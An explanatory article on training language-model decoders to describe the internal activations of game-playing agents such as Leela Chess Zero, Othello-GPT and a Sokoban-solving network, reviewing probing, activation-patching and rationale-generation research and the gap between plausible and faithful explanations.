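# Language decoders for the internal states of game-playing and reinforcement-learning agents

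## What is a language decoder for a game-playing agent?

A language decoder for a game-playing agent is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary words, about the agent's internal numbers. The agent is a separate neural network that plays chess, Go or Othello, or solves a puzzle such as Sokoban, and it outputs only moves and evaluations. Researchers want decoders because several of these agents play better than any human, but none can explain its moves. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and its main method comes from earlier experiments in which one language model interpreted the internal numbers of another.

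*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives an example of a chess position in which White has only one winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Given this position, the network outputs the knight move. Someone might then ask, in English, whether the network worked out the rook move before settling on the knight move, or whether it simply favours knight moves that look like this one. The output is the same in both cases, so the answer has to come from inside the network.

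### From a position to a move

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the intermediate layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project, as having 15 layers with 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. That comes to 65,536 numbers after every layer and nearly a million for one position, none of them labeled with a concept such as "rook" or "threat".

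The move a Leela chess network prefers can change several times between its first and last layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the activations after each layer of a smaller Leela network and fed them into the part that picks the move, skipping the remaining layers. On one puzzle with a forced mate in two, the preferred move was a queen move at the start, then a greedy capture, a check by layer 9 and a slower rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice became the preferred move only at the end. An accurate description of the network's internal state may therefore differ from layer to layer, and whoever builds a decoder has to choose which layers it reads.

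The stack feeds a policy head, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the result of the game. Leela's value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4's policy head fills in a 64-by-64 table of scores, with a row for the square a piece leaves and a column for the square where it lands. For the position above, the knight move appears only as a high score in the row for the knight's square and the column for g6.

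A single pass is one trip through the network's layers. An engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds strong moves, usually also searches. Leela's engine runs its network repeatedly on positions that might arise. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy head suggests which moves to explore, the value head scores the positions reached, the search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the most visited move. The search produces a principal variation, the line of best play for both sides, which here is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate.

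Search adds a great deal of strength. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament in which Leela's policy network alone rated 2292 on the Elo scale, where higher is stronger, and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. For AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled, the figures were 1777 and 2470. (These ratings compare the programs with each other and do not translate into human ratings.)

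The distinction between a search and a single pass through the network matters more for a decoder than the ratings do. A search leaves a printable record of the lines it examined, while a single pass leaves only activations. Decoders read those activations, and their descriptions may not hold for the full engine, which can reject the network's first choice after a few hundred simulations.

### The agents

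Four agents recur in this research. The first is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that learns by playing against itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that engines built on Leela's newer networks have beaten Stockfish, the usual champion, in several computer tournaments. Leela is a family of networks of different sizes. Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues each studied one with about 109 million parameters (adjustable weights), while BT4 has 191 million according to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, so a finding about one network may not apply to the other.

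KataGo plays Go and has the same two heads and kind of search as Leela. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) appeared, and its policy network could compete with top professionals even without search. It also has outputs that Leela lacks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) lists a predicted final score and, for every point on the board, a number between 1 and −1 that predicts which player will own it at the end of the game. The predicted owner of a corner can therefore be read directly from KataGo's output, without a decoder.

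Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned Othello from lists of moves without being shown the board or told the rules. Its best-known version was trained on random legal games, so it predicts legal moves rather than good ones and is only loosely an agent.

The last of the four, DRC, solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push may ruin the level. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that some of those activations form maps of the level, in which a high number on a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction.

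### What a probe can and cannot tell

The older tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property. A researcher runs thousands of positions through the agent, records the activations, labels each position (for example, by whether there is a black rook on e5) and fits the classifier. If it predicts the label correctly for new positions, the activations carry that information.

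However, the researcher has to think of each property beforehand and train a new probe for it. A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. To test that, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. When Taufeeque and colleagues did this in Sokoban, editing activations along the directions found by a probe for future box movements made DRC switch to a different action in 82.5% of cases. With a probe for the agent's own future movements, the figure was 20.7%. Some of the difference arose because the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. But editing the agent-movement maps directly succeeded 53.2% of the time in the same test, so the probe had probably missed much of what the network uses.

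A decoder can describe properties of an agent's internal state that researchers did not choose in advance. Its output alone does not show whether the agent uses the information present in that state.

### Where trained decoders come from

In early attempts, researchers inserted a language model's activations into a copy of the same model and asked the copy what they meant, without training it to interpret them. The results were brittle because activations from the middle of a network differ from the inputs its early layers normally receive. In *LatentQA*, which had circulated since 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) instead trained the copy to interpret activations.

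The researchers first give the target model, the one to be read, a prompt telling it to be a pirate, followed by an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. A separate language model writes questions and answers about the pirate instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate." The researchers record the target's activations at layer 15 and insert them at the bottom of the decoder, in place of a run of placeholder tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The question follows, and training adjusts the decoder until it produces the known answer. The full training set had 16,732 such examples.

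If the decoder receives activations from the words "be a pirate", it can learn to just read off those words. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often withheld those activations and supplied only the ones from the question about the sky, which still carry traces of the instruction because a transformer mixes information from earlier words into later ones. In one test, the target had instructions to play a scientist, and its written answers fitted both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. The decoder, working from activations, picked out Shannon. A probe would have needed a list of candidate scientists to train on.

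Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled the recipe up to about a million examples. The decoder's prompt names the layer, then has one placeholder (a plain question mark) for each activation vector, that is, each list of numbers taken from the target, then the question. After the decoder's second layer, the method adds the target's vector to whatever the decoder has computed at the placeholder:

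h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's own activation at the placeholder, v is the vector from the target, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so that activations from different layers have comparable lengths when they enter the decoder.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders on three kinds of data: questions about planted instructions, taken from Pan and colleagues; yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive; and a task in which the decoder predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text can supply examples for the last task without human labelling. They then tested the decoders on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The decoders named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier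 interpretability method. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training but still reported frequent hallucinations.

### What changes when the agent is not a language model

Almost every step of this recipe relies on the target and the decoder being the same model, or nearly so. The decoder starts as a copy of the target, so it partly shares the space that the inserted vectors come from. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which a decoder reads a different model, but also a finding that models explain their own computations better than another model's, and in both cases all the models were language models.

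The formula above can't be applied to Leela, because Leela's vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the network, while the decoder's may have 2,048, and vectors of different lengths can't be added. Even if the lengths matched, the numbers would be unrelated, because no training has tied a direction in Leela's activations to the word "pawn". The agent and decoder therefore need a bridge, a set of trained layers that turns the agent's activations into something the decoder can use, and it has to learn the whole correspondence from scratch. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) converts BT4's activations into 32 vectors that fill placeholder positions, much as in an Activation Oracle. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives the decoder access to the agent's activations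 at many of its layers. It also adds new tokens for the squares and pieces, since a language model's existing entries for "bishop" and "knight" come with meanings from outside chess.

The training data has to change too. Leela takes only a board as input, so nobody can tell it to adopt a persona or play for a draw and then ask a decoder about that instruction. The decoder also can't be trained to predict neighbouring words, because there are none. The ground truth, meaning the independently known answers used for training and scoring, can come only from the rules of the game, an engine or the agent's own outputs.

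A decoder for a language model can often succeed by reconstructing the text behind the activations and answering from that, a problem that Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. A chess network avoids this problem because it has no text to reconstruct, but a decoder that knows some chess could recover the board from the activations and answer many questions without reading anything else from them.

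### Questions about the board, the plan and the goal

How much that matters depends on the question. "Which black piece can capture on g6?" is a question about the board, and the rules of the game determine the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues use a program to generate and check any number of such answers. But the board is the agent's input, so a correct answer shows that the bridge passes on information about the board and gives little evidence of how the agent chose its move.

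The question "What does the agent intend after the pawn takes the knight?" is about a plan, meaning a represented sequence of future actions that influences what the agent does now. An engine can supply the best continuation, rook to h4, but the agent's activations may not contain that move. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves. They reasoned that there is no reason to expect the best line inside a network that misses the solution, and that some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing what it was. A decoder is wanted for finding those unknown lines, but there is no answer key to check its output against.

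Evidence about plans therefore has to involve the agent's behaviour. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) treats DRC's predicted box movements as a plan because changing the activations behind the prediction also changed where the boxes went. A decoder's report of a plan should meet the same standard before anyone calls it faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the move rather than just sounding plausible. The paper also found no mechanism in DRC for comparing plans, so a question such as "what else did it consider?" may have no true answer, even if a decoder gives a fluent reply.

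An agent's goal is the outcome its choices are directed towards across different situations. The knight sacrifice reveals very little about Leela's goal, because the move fits an agent that aims at checkmate, one that aims to win by any means, and one that reproduces whatever move a search would visit most, which is the target Leela's policy head was trained on. Pan and colleagues' data includes 4,670 examples labelled as goals, but those goals are instructions that somebody typed into the prompt, so the right answers were known from the start. Leela was given no such instruction, so testing a decoder's answer about its goal would require finding positions where the candidate goals call for different moves and seeing which move Leela plays.

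## What have probes found inside game-playing networks?

A decoder can only report what the agent's activations contain, and researchers began studying those contents before anyone attached a language model to such an agent. With probes, they have found board positions, human chess concepts, moves that come later in a line of play and, in Sokoban, whole routes for boxes. Information is decodable if a probe predicts it better than a suitable baseline does, such as the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. It is causally used if intervening on it changes the agent's moves as predicted. A decoder can give correct answers from information that is merely decodable, but to explain a move it needs information that the agent uses.

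### The board

Leela and KataGo receive the board as input, so one would expect to find it in their activations. Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. Working out the board from that list takes nontrivial computation, because a new disc flips every line of enemy discs that it traps and can therefore change the colour of many squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of the network on 20 million random legal games and another on human championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they left every game that opens on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data.

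They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers and picks the highest. Its error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. A slightly larger nonlinear probe had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh of eight layers. A more powerful probe might compute the board state on its own from traces of the moves. If so, the nonlinear probe should also have done well on the untrained network, but its error rate there stayed above 25%.

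Li and colleagues edited this internal board and found that the network uses it to predict moves. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a different state for one chosen square. Later layers partly restored the original board, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at each one. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were scored against the edited board. The edit also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 for the unedited predictions.

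The linear probe's failure depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, which raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75.0% to 99.6%. A pattern of activations that means "belongs to the player to move" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can turn it into "black". Editing also became simpler, since adding one vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position, or erase one, with 0.02.

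This matters for decoders because the same information can look present or absent depending on the terms used to look for it. Leela's designers built the "mine and yours" scheme into its input. Jenner and colleagues explain that the input marks pieces as the player's or the opponent's and rotates the board so that the side to move is always at the same end. To describe Black's pawn on h7, a decoder has to translate from that scheme, which requires working out whose turn it is.

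Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the list of legal moves was often correct at an earlier layer than all 64 squares of the internal board. Late in a game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board. Yet editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. An explanation of a late move based on the board could therefore mention only information that the network uses and still leave out part of how it found the move.

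Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended this finding beyond one small network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the harder game of chess by training two small language models to predict the next character in 16 million games played by people on the site Lichess, written as plain text. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six pieces in two colours (13 classes) with 99.6% accuracy. On an untrained network its accuracy was 74.7%, presumably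 because so many squares are empty or hold the piece one would expect. We would therefore learn nothing about the agent from a decoder that scored 75% on such questions.

Karvonen edited the model's internal board to remove a piece that the model was about to move. He subtracted the vector for that piece, such as a pawn on c2, from the activations and left the written list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, but it also weakened the model's representation of the other pawns. So the chess board, too, can be decoded and is used by the model, but an edit aimed at one fact can also affect related ones.

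### Player skill and chess concepts

Karvonen also looked for the strength of the players, which, unlike the board position, doesn't follow from the moves by fixed rules. The model's input text contains no ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating their strength should help the model predict the next move. A linear probe separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

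To test whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the resulting vector to the model's computation. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting from 16.7% to 43.2%, while subtracting the vector lowered it to 5.9%. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. He suggests that random moves resemble weak play, so the model continues in that style unless the vector is added.

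Player skill can thus be decoded from the model, and the model uses it. A decoder would be useful for facts like this, which inspecting the board would not reveal. However, this model learned to imitate people of every level, and estimating a player's rating would be much less useful to an agent trained only to win against itself.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it was trained without human games or any reward for human-like play. Many of these concepts became predictable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. This timing suggests that AlphaZero may use the concepts to choose moves, but the probes show only that the concepts can be decoded.

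A probe for human concepts can also find only concepts that humans have already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for AlphaZero concepts that strong players might not share, and tried to teach them to grandmasters through puzzles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance leaves Black with a lasting weakness. A grandmaster put the bishop on e3 at once, the natural developing move. The grandmaster identified AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on this concept before training and in two of four afterwards.

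One person and four puzzles are far too few to show that the concept was learned, and the paper's claim that it is learnable is only speculation. In this example, AlphaZero supplied moves and lines of play, and the grandmaster, after seeing them, explained that the bishop move provokes a weakness and gives White something to attack with a pawn. A decoder would have to produce that kind of explanation from AlphaZero's activations. It would also need some safeguard against explanations that a grandmaster finds convincing but that are unrelated to how AlphaZero chose the move.

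### Later moves in chess

The knight sacrifice on g6 works only because a rook can give checkmate on h4 after the pawn captures it. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. They numbered both sides' moves in one sequence, so the knight move is first, the pawn's capture second and the rook move third.

The researchers needed positions that a network could hardly solve with simple heuristics. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network could solve and a smaller Leela network could not. This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original set. The results below are weaker for the other 17%.

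Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to change the activations of h4 and nothing else. Their main method, activation patching, works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability it gives to the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing one piece, so that the network no longer prefers that move. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
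3. Run the original position again, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers carry on as normal.
4. See how far the probability of the winning move has fallen.

If it has fallen a lot, the choice depends on information that square held at that layer. The change in step 2 has to be subtle, or nearly everything inside the network will differ. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated many random changes and kept those that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network.

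They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In the example, patching has the largest effect in the early layers at h6, where the two positions differ. In the middle layers the effect is largest at h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers at g6, where the knight is about to go. Over all puzzles, patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that play none of these three roles averaged 0.55.

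The next experiment suggests that h4 matters because of the future rook move, and not just because it is an important square in this position. Leela is a transformer, so it moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which controls how much one square receives from the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first, or from h4 to g6 in the example. Information would have to travel in this direction, from a later move to an earlier one, if the network chose the knight's sacrifice partly because of the rook's checkmate.

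Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% to 18%). Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. So the connection is very important in a minority of puzzles, and in the others Leela must also rely on other means to find its move.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose weights follow the way a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads may work out what a piece could do from its new square. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, except to the square the piece came from, and only in the heads for that type of piece. The network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads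 for other pieces had little effect.

Their last experiment asked whether the activations reveal which move the third move is. The design of the probe follows that of the head in layer 12:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here t₁ is the landing square of the first move, which is visible in Leela's output, and y is a candidate for t₃, the landing square of the third move. The vectors h_t₁ and h_y are the activations at those two squares, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The formula gives each of the 64 candidates a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, while the same probe on a network with random weights reached 15%. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes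 from.

In these positions the third move can be decoded, and the network uses it to a varying degree. The correct answers behind the 92% figure came from the puzzle database, and they count as Leela's own line only because the researchers had kept puzzles with one best line that Leela solves. The figure does not cover quiet positions or positions that Leela gets wrong, and Sandmann and colleagues describe puzzles in which other influences override the look-ahead before the network chooses a move. Jenner and colleagues also looked at only one line per position, so they did not show that Leela compares lines.

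Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer and alternative lines in the same network. He found that in seven-move lines, probe accuracy drops with each later move and is low for the seventh, though still above that of a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square had an effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which squares the moves landed on. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move landed on the same square as the player's third and the fifth move landed elsewhere. There was barely any effect when the fifth move captured on the square the opponent had just reached.

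The mechanism also varies from line to line. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out also carries information back from fifth and seventh moves, and it matters most in lines that end in checkmate. A different head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't. A decoder trained mainly on mating puzzles might therefore learn to read the first head and do badly where Leela relies on the second.

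The opponent's moves are the clearest example in chess of information that probes can decode but that the network doesn't visibly use. Probes could find these moves in Leela's activations, but patching the square of an opponent's move had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, as long as the square wasn't also the target of one of the player's moves. Cruz points out that patching can miss indirect effects spread over many components, so this doesn't prove that Leela ignores the opponent's replies. But even if a decoder named the opponent's reply correctly, that wouldn't show whether the reply affected Leela's choice.

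To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good and to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the choice depends on how promising both lines are. So it may well be possible to say what else the network considered in such positions. Cruz says that his methods cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

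### Routes in Sokoban

In chess, the researchers could check a predicted later move only against the best line. Sokoban allows a more direct check, because predictions can be compared with where the agent later pushes the boxes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this check to look for plans in a DRC agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates their consequences, and lets these influence what it does.

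They guessed that DRC would store its plan square by square, in the form of two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't do so again in this level.
- Box Push Direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill in the labels only after it had finished the level. These labels are better ground truth for a claim about the agent's plan than an engine's best line, because they include the agent's blunders and don't assume that it plays well.

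The smallest probe uses only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. A larger one also uses the activations for the eight surrounding squares. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained probes of the same two sizes on the raw board, to see how well a probe could predict from the layout of walls, boxes and targets. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would score well. The table therefore gives F1 scores, which combine how often the probe is right when it names a direction with the share of true cases it finds, with 1 being perfect. The ranges cover the four directions, and the activations come from the middle of DRC's three layers.

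| Concept | Squares the probe reads | From DRC's activations | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction | 9 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Box Push Direction | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box Push Direction | 9 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

Both concepts are clearly decodable. Including the neighbouring squares as input improves the baseline a good deal but improves the probes on activations only a little, so DRC seems to store the plan for a square in the activations at that square.

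Bush and colleagues also tested whether DRC represents a plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead did only somewhat better than the same probes on the raw board. DRC therefore appears to represent routes rather than the action it will take at each step. A decoder can read from its activations where a box will go, but may not be able to read which move the agent will make seven steps later.

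DRC runs through its layers three times before each action, and its plan takes shape over these runs, called ticks. In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and decoded the plan after each tick. Averaged over all the levels, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well as the ticks went on. In hand-picked examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. A decoder that reads DRC after the first tick could therefore accurately report a plan that the agent is about to drop.

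The causal test used two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. In one set the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in the other it could push a box along a short or a long route. It would normally choose the short one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. Interventions on a box's route succeeded in 56.2% of cases at the first layer, 72.7% at the second and 80.6% at the third. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average.

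These concepts can be decoded, and the agent uses them. Small probes read box routes best from the second layer, but changing the third layer had more effect on what the agent did. Choosing a decoder's layer by probe accuracy alone may therefore miss the layer with the most influence on the agent's behavior.

The same kind of edit could also improve DRC's play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor and blocks access to the rest of the puzzle. DRC solved none of these without extra ticks. After Bush and colleagues edited its activations to encode that it would move in the right direction, for example into the corridor, it solved levels that it otherwise failed.

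Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC network and found its plan without probes, by looking through all 96 of its channels. Each channel is a map with one number for each square. They classed 59 as "path channels", which hold routes for boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, though 21 of those had no pattern they could name. When they erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

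After locating the plan, the researchers could study how the network's weights build it. DRC applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels mark the first squares of a route next to boxes and targets. Others extend the route. If the "right" channel is active on one square, they raise its activation on the next square to the right, and matching kernels extend routes backwards from the targets. A separate, weaker set lets routes turn, so they run straight where they can. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the extension kernels spread back along the route, erasing a dead end and leaving room for another path.

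When two routes compete for the same box, each direction's channel suppresses the others until only the strongest is left. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active. Their group's earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that DRC's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance, but reported no mechanism for comparing plans. This suppression is such a mechanism, at least for alternative routes of a single box.

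DRC usually takes the shorter of two paths without measuring either, because paths grow by a few squares per tick and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer route. A decoder's explanation that DRC "chose this route because it is shorter" would fit most of the agent's behaviour but misdescribe the computation, since the path channels contain no value for length.

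The strongest check on this account is that it predicts the effect of changing the weights. DRC had trained only on 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that longer paths would fade before they connected, so they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4. With this change, the agent solved a 40×40 level.

They also offer an explanation for why their direct edits to the agent-movement maps worked so much better than edits along a probe's directions. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan, and changing those has no effect on the agent. (For box movements, the direct edits did only about four percentage points better, at 86.3%.) The same concern applies to decoders. Training a decoder to give correct answers rewards it for using any activations that correlate with the right answer, whether or not the agent acts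 on them.

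## Why not simply ask a language model to explain the agent's moves?

Anyone can paste a chess position and a move into a language model and ask why the move is good. This requires no bridge and no access to the agent's activations, and the answer is often useful. In years of work on explanations from outside the network, researchers have tested whether people like them, whether they are true of the position and whether a player can use them, but not whether they match the computation that produced the move.

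### Explanations learned from people thinking aloud

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They argued that people are often not conscious of their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still learn something from these explanations. They tested this approach on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between logs.

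Twelve people recorded themselves playing while thinking aloud, which gave 225 actions paired with remarks. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces a suitable remark for any situation, so that every situation had a known correct answer. They then trained a network of the kind used at the time to translate between human languages. It produced a remark from the action and the board before and after it. In new situations, the remark matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. The network had learned which remark suits which situation, but the correct answers came from rules about human remarks, not from anything the agent computed.

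In a second test, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task in the same way. One gave rationales, one only announced its actions ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. More participants ranked the robot with rationales first than either of the others, and one felt that its remarks showed them what it was thinking. But Ehsan and colleagues state that such rationales "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process".

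*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) described a larger version, this time with a network that learned from real speech. The game paused for ten seconds after each action while the player explained it aloud, and 60 players produced over 2,000 explanations. The researchers trained two generators, one that received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog and one that received the whole board. Both also received the frog's position, its last action and the number of lives left. The researchers mention Q-learning for Frogger. An agent trained this way chooses actions from a table of expected rewards, but neither generator received that table.

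For the same step to the right, the first generator explained that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second that a more central position leaves more time to react. Both reasons sound sensible. They differ because the generators received different portions of the board, and neither had any information about why the agent chose that step over another.

In a study with 128 people, both generators' rationales scored better than random remarks from the collected speech and worse than the best human rationales. Another 65 people compared the two generators directly. They preferred the whole-board rationales by 48 to 15 when asked which gave them more confidence in the agent, and by 46 to 17 when asked what they would want from a robot that had just made a mistake. With the fuller rationale, one of them wrote, "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the rationale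 might describe reasoning that never took place. These studies couldn't check it against an agent's reasoning, because the actions in the videos came from human players. The ratings do measure how people react to rationales, which is what Ehsan and colleagues wanted to know. The researchers recommend adding other methods where someone needs a deeper technical explanation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

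An explanation is plausible if someone who knows the game would accept it as a good reason for the move, but it is faithful only if it matches the computation that produced the move. The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how an explanation can be plausible but not faithful.

Suppose two agents both play the knight move. The first represents the rook's later checkmate on h4 and chooses the knight move partly because of it, as Leela seems to do in some puzzles. The second has learned that knight moves to g6 tend to be strong in positions that look like this one, and it represents no later moves. A language model that receives the position and the move would explain both agents' choices the same way, by saying that White gives up the knight so that the rook can deliver mate. This explanation is true of the position and plausible for both agents, but it is faithful only to the first agent's reasoning.

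A stronger language model wouldn't help, because it would get the same input for both agents. Changing the position, for example by adding a black bishop that guards h4, would reveal the difference. The first agent would probably look for another move, while the second might still give its knight away. Anyone who believed the rationale would then mispredict the second agent's move.

### Chess commentary

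Chess players have written far more explanations than Frogger players. In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues collected 11,578 games from GameKnot, an online forum where members comment on games move by move. This gave them about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments. They sorted the comments into six categories: descriptions of the move, judgements of its quality, comparisons with other moves, plans, the state of the game, and general remarks. Their system generated comments in only the first three categories, using features such as threats and scores from an external engine.

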